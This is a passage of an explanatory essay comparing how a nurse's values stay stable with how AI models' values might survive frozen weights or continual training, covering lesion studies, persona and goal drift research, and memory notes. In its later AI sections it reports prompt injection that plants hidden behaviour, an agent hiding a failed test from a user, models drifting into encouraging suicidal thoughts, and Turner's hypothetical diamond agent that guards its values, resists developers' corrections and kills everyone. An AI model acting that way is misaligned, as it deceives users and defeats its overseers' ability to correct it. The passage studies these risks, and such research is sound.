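The surprise condition makes a large difference over a career. Suppose the nurse uses her caution once a day, 220 days a year, or 4,400 times in twenty years. If every use opened it to change and current experience replaced 0.1% of it each time, only about 1% of the original would remain. If only one use in a hundred were surprising enough to open it, about 96% would remain.

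The 0.1% is invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the figure. Frequent use threatens a value only if routine use opens it to change, and the experiments most favourable to reconsolidation suggest that it doesn't. On most days the nurse counts the crates, the total matches the delivery note and nothing surprises her. Her caution is also old and strong, which should make it even harder to open to change.

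Recall can also strengthen a memory. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that mice became more fearful after a reminder, as long as it didn't lead to extinction, and that this depended on the same kind of restabilising. If values behaved like this, finding a crate missing during a count would reinforce the nurse's caution. Updating could also keep an old value useful, for example by extending the caution she learned with drug doses to pallets. Repeated surprises in the other direction, such as careful colleagues losing their jobs while careless ones were promoted, could weaken the same value.

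Reconsolidation could strengthen or weaken a value, depending on what people experience just after something surprises them. But researchers still disagree about whether they can reliably produce it for simple fears in people, and nobody has tested it on values. For now, the evidence is too uncertain to treat reconsolidation as a threat to stable values or as an explanation of them.

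## What brain damage shows about where values are kept

Even if the nurse's caution draws on many memories and habits, all of them might need the same small part of the brain to affect what she does. Damage to that part could then undo a value that twenty years of new learning had not changed.

Studies of patients with brain damage can test, in people rather than mice, whether values depend on particular circuits or are spread through everything a person has learned. If they depend on particular circuits, an injury to those circuits should change someone's priorities while sparing intelligence and memory. If they are spread out, a small injury anywhere in the brain should weaken them only slightly.

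### What the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does

Most of these studies concern the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) write in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the region has no sharp borders. Damage there usually results from a tumour and its removal, a burst blood vessel, a stroke or a head injury.

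The region seems to help people keep track of what things are worth to them. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also choose apples over plums, but patients with this damage are less consistent. They also keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Damage that makes people rank foods less consistently might also affect how they rank their values, though choosing between fruits is very different from weighing honesty against loyalty.

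In a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks. Two make money in the long run and two lose it, but the payouts are too irregular to track consciously. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad one. Patients keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

Antonio Damasio and colleagues explain this with the somatic marker hypothesis. They propose that thinking about a possible outcome normally sets off a bodily emotional response, which steers the choice, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the thought to the response. Schneider and Koenigs object that the hypothesis doesn't explain why patients also produce false memories or often become more irritable.

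### EVR and Phineas Gage

Eslinger and Damasio described the best-known modern patient, EVR, in 1985. He had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged this region on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs report that he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

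Textbooks often pair EVR with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through Gage's head, and friends said he was "no longer Gage". But the evidence about him is limited. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, notes that little has been added since an account published in 1868, and that much of what people have written about him is wrong. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don’t tell you about Phineas Gage* reports that Richard Griggs found distortions, omissions or errors in most of 23 psychology textbooks. Gage later drove horse-drawn coaches in Chile, which suggests he hadn't lost all sense of responsibility.

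Similar injuries can also have very different effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a wound much like Gage's, whom researchers tested over eight years. He had some trouble making decisions, which standard tests missed, but his emotions, behaviour and social life didn't change in the way Gage's reportedly did. Only one side of his brain was damaged, so the other side may have compensated.

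### Damage in infancy

EVR had decades of ordinary moral learning before his injury. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a car at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings.

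The woman seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She went on to steal from her family, shoplift, lie constantly and attack people. The man ran up large debts, committed petty thefts and often lied for no apparent reason. Neither showed guilt or remorse.

The two young adults also knew less about moral and social rules than patients injured as adults. Those injured as adults can usually state moral rules and solve hypothetical social problems when tested, even though they handle such problems badly in life. The two young adults did poorly on these tests too, and approached moral dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. Their conduct was also worse. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who generally didn't steal or attack anyone and whose bad decisions usually hurt themselves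 most.

This contrast suggests that people need the region, or its neighbours, to learn moral rules but not to remember them afterwards. However, it rests on only two people, and the man's damage was confined to the right side and covered a wide area. A later study by Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people with early damage were more accepting of selfish harm than people injured as adults. One person with early damage thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*.

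There is at least one apparent exception. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old with almost no working frontal lobes whose social and emotional abilities were considerably preserved. But the Iowa man also caused little trouble in his first years at school, so this child might still have developed difficulties later.

### How patients answer moral dilemmas

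Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested moral judgement more directly. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients who had injured both sides of the prefrontal cortex as adults, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Each scenario ended with a question about whether the person would do a particular thing.

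The six patients answered normally when the scenario had no moral content. They also answered normally when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The groups differed only on "personal" dilemmas, in which the act would normally arouse strong emotion, and only on some of those:

- **Low conflict.** In eight scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the healthy people almost unanimously said no. Every one of the six patients said no too.
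- **High conflict.** In 13 scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save several people, the healthy people disagreed among themselves. The patients were more likely to say yes in all 13.

On the high-conflict dilemmas, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person had a 50% chance of agreeing to such an act, a patient would have about an 82% chance. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only six patients, and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

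According to interviews and relatives' reports, five of the six patients had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew that one should not hurt people and should save as many as possible. When only the first rule applied, they followed it. When the two rules conflicted, healthy people felt a strong aversion to the harmful act, which often decided their answer. The patients did not feel this aversion.

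Another explanation concerns imagination more than emotion. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* suggests that patients with ventromedial damage struggle to take account of anything that isn't in front of them, including other people's intentions and the future effects of their own actions. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that these patients pay too little attention to intent. For example, they are unusually lenient towards a person who tries to hurt someone and fails.

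Reduced emotion can't be the whole explanation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, even though refusing costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this is the opposite of the calculating choices they make in moral dilemmas, and that the game involves real money while the dilemmas are hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the injury weakens concern for others but also makes anger harder to control.

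### Knowing a rule and caring about it

Moral knowledge is the ability to say what a rule requires, and moral motivation is the influence the rule has on what someone does. In most people the two go together, but if the nurse had EVR's injury, she might still explain to a trainee why every delivery must be counted, then sign for the next one without counting it.

She would still endorse caution, but it would no longer guide her choices, so whether she would still value it depends partly on what counts as a value. The panel studies measured endorsement by questionnaire, so they might have found EVR's values quite stable. AI developers who test a model mainly by asking it what honesty requires could miss a similar gap between what it endorses and what it does.

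The separation isn't complete. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested 20 patients with damage involving this region and found them worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone who can't see that a colleague is upset may seem not to care, and knowing the rule against hurting people is of limited use if they don't notice when someone is hurt.

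Motivation may also have several parts, and ventromedial damage may spare some of them. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs of child refugees. Before each photograph, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people, although the researchers had expected the ventromedial patients to avoid that option.

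The groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up reliably. Such patients have also long been reputed to do well in the laboratory and badly outside it. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people overheard a stranger talking about a personal tragedy before playing a game with money. Healthy people gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients did not. Perhaps patients are willing to think about someone's distress but feel too little in response to act on it.

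### Changed values or lost control

EVR's values may have stayed the same despite his troubles. He might have wanted security as much as ever but been unable to plan for it. Other patients with this damage come up with fewer workable solutions when researchers ask them to plan a budget or find an apartment. They might also act on impulses they would once have held back.

Schneider and Koenigs report that patients share less money with anonymous partners and repay less of what a partner has entrusted to them. Poor planning doesn't explain this, because dividing a sum of money takes no planning. Weak self-control still could, if keeping the money is the first impulse and sharing it takes restraint.

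Asp and colleagues (2012) came closest to measuring values directly. They found that patients with damage to this region held stronger authoritarian and fundamentalist beliefs. An outburst or a bad investment may be a lapse, but a patient's answers to a questionnaire are considered views, so this result suggests that the injury can change what people endorse as well as what they do. However, such beliefs mix values with opinions about the world, and patients who had become less critical of forceful statements in general would also score higher.

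None of these studies gave people a questionnaire like Schwartz's both before and after an injury. That is nearly impossible with accidents, but surgeons often know weeks ahead that they will remove a tumour. Researchers could test patients before and after surgery, comparing those with tumours in this region to those with tumours elsewhere. Even then, a slow-growing tumour might have changed someone's values, or given the brain time to compensate, before the first questionnaire.

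### Frontotemporal dementia and the sense of a different person

In frontotemporal dementia, the frontal and temporal lobes gradually waste away, usually in middle or early old age. The behavioural variant mainly affects conduct. Patients may become dishonest, behave inappropriately, lose empathy and stop caring about social norms.

They also answer moral dilemmas unusually. According to the 2026 review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, they tend to judge by outcomes and may treat a failed attempt at harm as acceptable. They have particular difficulty with low-conflict scenarios, which the six patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues answered normally. The disease also damages other areas, including the amygdala, so it may remove reactions that an injury to one region leaves intact.

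Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives and friends of patients whether the person they knew was still there. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, 58), which mainly destroys control of the muscles. The table gives average ratings.

| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
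|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How impaired in daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity alone can't explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most like strangers. Relatives also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 others, such as humour and creativity. Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether relatives felt the patient had become someone else. With other symptoms equal, each standard deviation of moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had almost none.

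The finding about memory is less secure than it looks. Among the Alzheimer's patients, whose memory problems the survey covered in most detail, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant but is too large to dismiss in a group of 114. However, another study, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, found no correlation between a partner's memory symptoms and the carer's sense that the relationship had continued.

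The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who feels she is living with a stranger may judge her husband less loyal for that reason. Strohminger and Nichols recruited through online support groups, which may attract people who find the illness especially hard. They also measured how patients seemed to others, so a man who still valued kindness but could no longer restrain himself would count as having changed morally.

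Patients' own accounts might not settle the matter. *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)* (Kane, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,246 caregivers, and only 36% said the person they cared for had been mostly or fully aware of their symptoms. We would expect this if people lose the standards they would have used to notice the change, but the disease might also damage self-awareness separately.

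### People who lose their past and keep their character

The patient K.C. seems to have kept his values despite amnesia, which suggests that people don't work out their values from remembered experiences. He lost nearly all of his hippocampus, on both sides, in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He couldn't relive a single event from his life, though he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite, cooperative and friendly.

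But K.C. had changed in one respect. He and others remembered him as an outgoing thrill-seeker, and after the accident he was quiet and reserved. He may have come to value stimulation, in Schwartz's sense, less than before, or his temperament may have changed. His injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, so memory loss may not have caused the change.

Studies of other patients support this point. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with amnesia can still judge their own traits accurately. *Sameness and the self* cites evidence that they usually still feel like the same person. However, these studies tested what patients know about themselves more than how they behave.

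Damage to the hippocampus does affect some moral choices. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save several, whereas ventromedial damage makes people more willing. The hippocampal patients' skin responses also showed more emotion during the task. Perhaps they couldn't picture the people who would be saved as vividly as the harmful act.

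So a person can probably keep a value after forgetting the events she may have needed to acquire it. The nurse could forget the patient harmed by a miscounted dose and still count carefully. Amnesia largely spares general knowledge, habits and emotional reactions, so it doesn't show whether her caution is spread through all three.

### Storing a value and putting it to use

An injury can disrupt a value without destroying the place where the brain stores it, just as cutting the cable to a loudspeaker stops the music without damaging the recording. EVR's injury might have left his values stored across much of his cortex but damaged the connections through which they usually influenced his decisions.

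The evidence fits a mixture of the two possibilities better than either alone. Knowledge of moral rules survives ventromedial damage in adulthood, so it seems to be spread widely or stored elsewhere. Its influence on behavior seems to depend much more on particular circuits. The cases of people injured in infancy suggest that these circuits also help build the knowledge.

The other explanations of stability are therefore not enough on their own. Replay and resistant synapses might preserve everything the nurse has learned about caution, and her job might keep rewarding it, but an operation like EVR's could still leave her careless. Her twenty years of steady caution also depended on the circuits that turn what she knows into what she does. Healthy people in panel studies can rely on those circuits to keep working.

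## The case for freezing an AI system's weights

The nurse's values had to last through twenty years of changes in her brain. A developer can avoid this problem in an AI model by freezing its weights, so that nothing the model processes after release can change the network its values depend on. Other things that shape the model's behaviour can still change, though, and the freeze lasts only until the next version.

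### Whether leading laboratories still freeze their models

Freezing is still normal practice. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed. Ten months earlier, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor already updated its narrower Tab model several times a day.

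Grok 4.20 may be a partial exception. The website Aigazine reported in early 2026 that each week the model's developer gathered user feedback, adapted the model and tested it before release. Even if this is right, it sounds more like a quick series of separate versions than a model that learns while people use it.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes an experimental model that can adjust its own 27 billion weights. Its developers tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair.

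### Testing the model that people will use

The main argument for freezing an AI system's weights is that evaluation results can stay valid after testing ends. If evaluators test a model in 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios and it never deceives anyone, they can be about 95% confident that it deceives people in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations of that kind (3 ÷ 3,000). This figure holds as long as the weights stay frozen and people use the model in similar situations. Further training changes the network, so evaluators would have to test it again. If each of a thousand customers had a copy that learned separately, evaluators would need 3 million runs to get the same assurance about every copy, and they would have to repeat those runs after the next round of learning.

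The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the danger with an imagined coding assistant called CodeBot. It refuses to write malware when it is released, but it then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns to give way when people object. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses much less often, even though nobody attacked it.

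More frequent tests would help, but the Initiative warns that a model learning from everything would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting any safer. Developers could avoid this by pausing learning during each test, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. Developers would still have to pay for the tests, and the model could still change between them.

### Keeping safety training last

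In catastrophic forgetting, new training destroys what a model learned earlier. Developers do much of a language model's safety training late, so less training follows that could overwrite it. Freezing the weights afterward prevents any further overwriting.

Before releasing a model, developers carefully choose its training material. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains, they can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and include enough examples of good behaviour. Training after release would instead reward whatever made the model successful at its job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

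Freezing also helps developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. If they leave such material out of its early training, a frozen model can pick up only as much of it as fits in its context, whereas a model that kept training could absorb all of it over time. Filters might catch some of it, but an attacker could supply it one piece at a time, which is much harder to detect than a whole file of suspicious examples.

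This argument assumes that learning on the job would often push a model in a bad direction, though some jobs would push it in a good one. The nurse's work rewarded careful counting, and an AI agent in the same warehouse might get similar feedback. But a developer with millions of users can't check what each of them rewards the way it can check its own training material before release.

### Tracing and undoing faults

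When a frozen model does something harmful, its developer can run the same conversation through the same weights to look for the cause, although replies vary somewhat from run to run. If the model had kept learning, the developer would need a copy of its weights saved at that moment, and the fault could come from the original training, later learning or both.

Whether a model's weights are frozen also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use slowly and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably understood the risk least. When the weights are frozen, the developer understands the model best and controls what it has learned, so it is the natural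 target for regulators.

An attack on a learning model could also do more lasting damage. Attackers already hide instructions in web pages or documents, hoping that an AI system will read and follow them. Such an attack normally works only if the system has access to something valuable at that moment. Sean Goedecke points out on his blog that if the system learned from what it read, an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in its weights and wait, perhaps for months, until someone gave the system access to payments.

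### How conversations change a frozen model

Freezing fixes only one of the two things that determine what a model does:

behaviour = f(weights, context)

A model's context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the system loads from memory. Evaluators can test only a tiny share of possible contexts, so even a model with frozen weights can behave in ways that no test covered.

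One example is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developer gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, an early Meta model, talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the same thing inside three newer models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. The researchers recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text, and calculated:

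Assistant Axis = average activations as itself − average activations while playing characters

This gives a direction in the model's internal activity. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the closer the model is to its usual character. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to that character. Emotional conversations and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

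The researchers also moved models along the axis. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. Keeping a model's activations within their normal range reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making it less capable. Developers could limit this kind of drift while leaving the weights frozen. But Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its character, so doing safety training last doesn't guarantee that its effects will hold throughout a conversation.

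Drift may not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports experiments in which models strayed from a user's instructions but the drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. A simplified version of the paper's explanation is:

new drift = (1 − *r*) × old drift + push

*r* is the fraction of the drift that the model corrects each turn, and the push is the drift that the conversation adds each turn. Drift settles where the correction equals the push, at push ÷ *r*, so whether a model is safe depends on that level. If each turn adds 0.1 and the model corrects 20%, drift settles at 0.5. Reminders that doubled the correction to 40% would halve the settled drift to 0.25.

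If the system has no stored memory, the drift also disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts from the state that evaluators tested. This resembles the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in surveys, although people seem to return to their baseline gradually rather than at once.

### How agents lose track of a goal

An agent that works for hours on one task has more time to drift than a chatbot. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated stock portfolio. The agents' instructions told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. No stock served both aims. The researchers measured drift at each step as:

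drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money invested for the goal − money invested against it) ÷ total budget

A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means the agent has completely abandoned its goal. An agent that put $80 of a $100 budget into profitable stocks and $20 into low-emission ones would score 0.2.

Over 30 steps, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the other models continue for ten steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

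In a harder version, agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within another ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old low-emission stocks.

These results come from ten runs per condition, and newer models may do better. The models' goals also came from written instructions, so the experiments didn't test whether a misleading record can weaken a value learned in training, such as honesty. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

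The results still show a weakness in testing before release. The researchers also checked which goal each model followed when a user directly contradicted its original instructions. Qwen3-235B did better on this test than every model except the two GPT-5 family models, yet it drifted when it inherited a bad record. Evaluators who relied on the simpler test would have overestimated its stability.

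### Notes that carry a change forward

Stored memory lets a change outlast the session. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes relying on stored memory instead of updating weights. After each task, the model writes short notes that it will always see and longer documents that it can look up. In the post's example, the model's context holds a million tokens (words or parts of words). If the model reserves half for the current task and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it can work for 50 days before it runs out of room. By then the developer may have released a new version, which can inherit the notes and compress them.

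Notes can change each time an agent rewrites them. Suppose an agent at the nurse's warehouse has a note telling it to skip the count for one trusted supplier, except for medicines. It rewrites its notes every evening and keeps the exception 99% of the time. After a year of 220 working days, the chance that the exception is still there is only 11% (0.99²²⁰). Without it, the agent would approve uncounted medicines, even though its weights are the same as on its first day. Its records would also show many uncounted deliveries, which might lead it to shorten the note to "skip counts". Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that memory can reinforce itself in this way and lock a system into one pattern of behaviour.

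Once a model can save the conclusions it reaches by reflecting on its own goals, those conclusions could also last. If several agents share a set of notes, one agent's mistake can affect all of them.

The advantage of notes is that people can read them. A manager who noticed the missing exception could restore it in a minute without changing anything else. She could also compare today's notes with last month's, or delete them all and return to the model that evaluators tested. A filter can check what the agent has kept as well as what it has read.

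Weight changes are much harder to undo selectively. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. A developer could restore an older copy of the weights, but this would also erase everything useful the model had learned since.

Readable notes have their own problems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that training a model to keep its notes short might make them too dense for people to follow easily. Months of notes would also be hard to reproduce in a test before release, because later entries depend on what happened after earlier ones. And because text is easy to copy, someone who wanted to spread harmful instructions to other agents would need only the files, whereas copying a change in the weights would require access to the weights.

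Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn this way. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes would be enough for nearly all practical work. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, thinks a system could never invent whole new fields of knowledge if it stored everything it learned in its context. Both could be right, since most jobs don't involve inventing a new field. For example, an agent could be very useful to a company by keeping notes on its suppliers and procedures.

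### Stability from one version to the next

Freezing a model's weights protects its values only until the developer replaces the model. Last Week in AI (2026) lists reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Each new version comes from further training, so its values could differ from its predecessor's. For someone who uses the same assistant through two years of updates, the stability of its values depends mostly on these replacements.

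Freezing the weights makes it easier to compare an AI system's old and new versions. A developer can keep the old version unchanged and give both the same tests on the same day. Researchers can't do this with people, because they can't go back and question a fifty-year-old nurse as she was at thirty.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a model behaves honestly in 99% of test cases, and its developer accepts any new version that scores no more than one percentage point below the last. After 20 updates, the score could fall to 79% even though every version passed the check. The developer would catch the decline by also comparing each version with the first.

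Faster releases also reduce the difference between freezing and continual training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that releasing a new version every day or every hour would be almost the same as having a model that never stopped learning. The remaining advantage of freezing would be the pause before each release, which would help only if it was long enough for proper tests. Notes inherited from earlier versions complicate those tests, because a new version may interpret them differently. Testing the new weights without the notes would miss this.

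### Stability without learning

*Transformer* compares a released model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, an amnesiac who tattoos clues on his body. The patients H.M. and K.C. had similar amnesia in real life. But even people with severe amnesia can still learn some things, such as new skills, while a frozen network's weights don't change at all.

A frozen model's values stay stable because its weights no longer change, whereas the nurse's brain never stopped learning. We therefore can't infer from the model's stability whether its values would survive further training. Someone who knew only that a frozen model had behaved well for a year might wrongly conclude that it was safe to resume training it.

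Safety may not require values that can survive decades of new experience, as a nurse's do. A hospital that relies on a model to check drug doses needs it to check them as carefully next month as it did in testing. If the model is never trained again, its values don't have to withstand new learning. Any developer can stop training a network, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that its values will survive continued training.

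But freezing preserves a model's faults along with its values. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that are often no better on day 500 than on day one, because a correction rarely affects anything beyond the incident that prompted it. If a model that checks drug doses had learned to be careless about one rare medicine, a pharmacist could correct it every week, but without a written note to refer to, it would repeat the mistake until its developer released a new version.

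## The case for continual training with safeguards

Continual training could correct the dose-checking model's carelessness before the next release, but it might also weaken the model's concern for patients. The nurse kept learning without losing her values. Supporters of continual training think developers could achieve something similar in a model, partly by copying what seems to keep people's values stable and partly by using tools that brains lack, such as saved copies of the model. So far they have mostly arguments and proposals, along with one coding model that its developer retrains on users' behaviour several times a day.

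### Old lessons in new situations

A system can keep a value and still act badly because its knowledge is out of date. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan gives the example of a self-driving car that has to follow traffic laws in 2025 and in 2030, after the laws have changed. A car that learned nothing in between would keep following the old laws. Similarly, if the nurse had stopped learning at thirty, she would still have been careful when she arrived in Rotterdam, but she wouldn't have known how to check a pallet.

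A developer could put the new traffic laws in the model's context or its notes, but Chan considers text-based memories crude compared with the brain's. Most of these workarounds also add only one layer of learning, whereas a person in their tenth year in a job builds on what they learned in the previous nine.

### How values can reinforce themselves

People's existing values affect what they learn from an event. If a colleague wins praise for signing quickly without counting, a person who values speed may conclude that counting wastes time, while the nurse may conclude that the colleague was lucky.

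A LessWrong commenter made this argument to Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a model's good character would survive open-ended learning. This was probably RohanS, who founded the AI safety laboratory Aether, since the commenter hoped to publish a sequence on continual learning with collaborators and RohanS's profile lists the 2026 sequence.

The commenter suggests that a model could do something similar through "self-verification", checking its behaviour against its existing character during training. Suppose 5% of an agent's successful runs involved some deception, such as hiding a failed test from a satisfied user. If the agent caught 90% of those runs and left them out of its training, only about 0.5% of the remaining runs would be deceptive. But the check depends on the value it protects. If the agent came to excuse half of the deceptive runs, their share would rise to 2.6%, and training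 on them might make it even more lenient.

A developer could avoid this by having a saved copy of the original model do the checking, much as old friends may do for a person.

Reflection might also strengthen values. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. The post infers that Anthropic expects such values to be more robust. It also warns that reflection can change values, as when people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians who care mainly about maximising welfare.

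The commenter thought character training before and during continual learning would more likely than not keep human-level AI systems well-behaved, but was somewhat less confident about superintelligent ones.

### Avoiding experiences that would change one's values

People also protect their values by choosing what they experience, and an AI agent might do this deliberately. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks of values as many separate influences on decisions that past rewards have built up. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Values drift when rewards substantially change the balance among these influences, as when cocaine creates an unusually strong desire for more cocaine.

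Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) imagines an AI that its developers have trained to want diamonds. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent already cares mainly about diamonds.
2. It learns enough about its own training to predict how an experience would change what it cares about.
3. It judges plans by how many diamonds they would produce, because that is what it cares about now.
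4. A plan that would make it care less about diamonds would produce fewer of them, so it rejects that plan.

For example, one plan might yield 10 diamonds a day for 1,000 days. Another might yield 15 a day, but after 100 days its rewards would have taught the agent to prefer chess and ignore diamonds. The first plan produces 10,000 diamonds and the second 1,500, so the agent chooses the first. Similarly, a person might turn down a well-paid sales job because she expects years of working on commission to make her manipulative.

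Some protection may not require foresight. *peligrietzer's shortform* on LessWrong points out that reinforcement is gradual, so a single rewarded experiment creates only a weak habit. Someone who tries ketamine before studying maths, and enjoys it, also learns what the habit would lead to. If her established values oppose those consequences, they can easily outweigh the new habit.

Turner has also suggested that an agent could, in principle, keep its values without controlling its experience. Reward strengthens the thoughts that precede it, so if captors stimulated the reward circuits in a prisoner's brain, the prisoner could vividly imagine saving a puppy and become more altruistic. Turner does not think people could do this in practice.

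The diamond argument assumes an agent that already has the right value and understands its own training, and both may be hard for developers to achieve. Turner presents the story as a plausible sketch with invented details, and leaves open how to ensure the value survives once the agent starts to reflect on itself. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* knows of no other direct approach to stability in deep networks, but expects this one to protect only an agent's most central goal. An agent that protected its helpfulness this way might still let its honesty erode.

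The argument applies equally to bad values. Turner's story is meant only to show that a chosen value could last, and its agent kills everyone to secure its diamonds. An agent that avoided anything likely to change its values might also resist its developers' corrections, and the rest of the case for continual training relies on those corrections. Developers would therefore have good reason to keep control of what the agent learns from.

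### Core beliefs and peripheral ones

Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison of a person's beliefs to a web. New experience touches the edge of the web, where beliefs change fairly easily. In Chan's version, the rules of logic and fundamental values are near the centre, where they have strong support and people hold them more tightly. An AI agent built this way could learn a supplier's new address at once, while a month of dealing with dishonest suppliers would hardly affect its own honesty.

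Chan sees parallels in how people protect a central hypothesis by revising supporting assumptions, and in how the neocortex learns quickly only when new information fits what it already knows. She asks whether developers could adapt replay and elastic weight consolidation to keep a set of core beliefs unchanged. Chan's 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* also raises the possibility that training could change a model's weights more selectively if the model can tell from context which task it is doing. For example, the model might learn that one customer likes blunt answers without becoming blunt with everyone.

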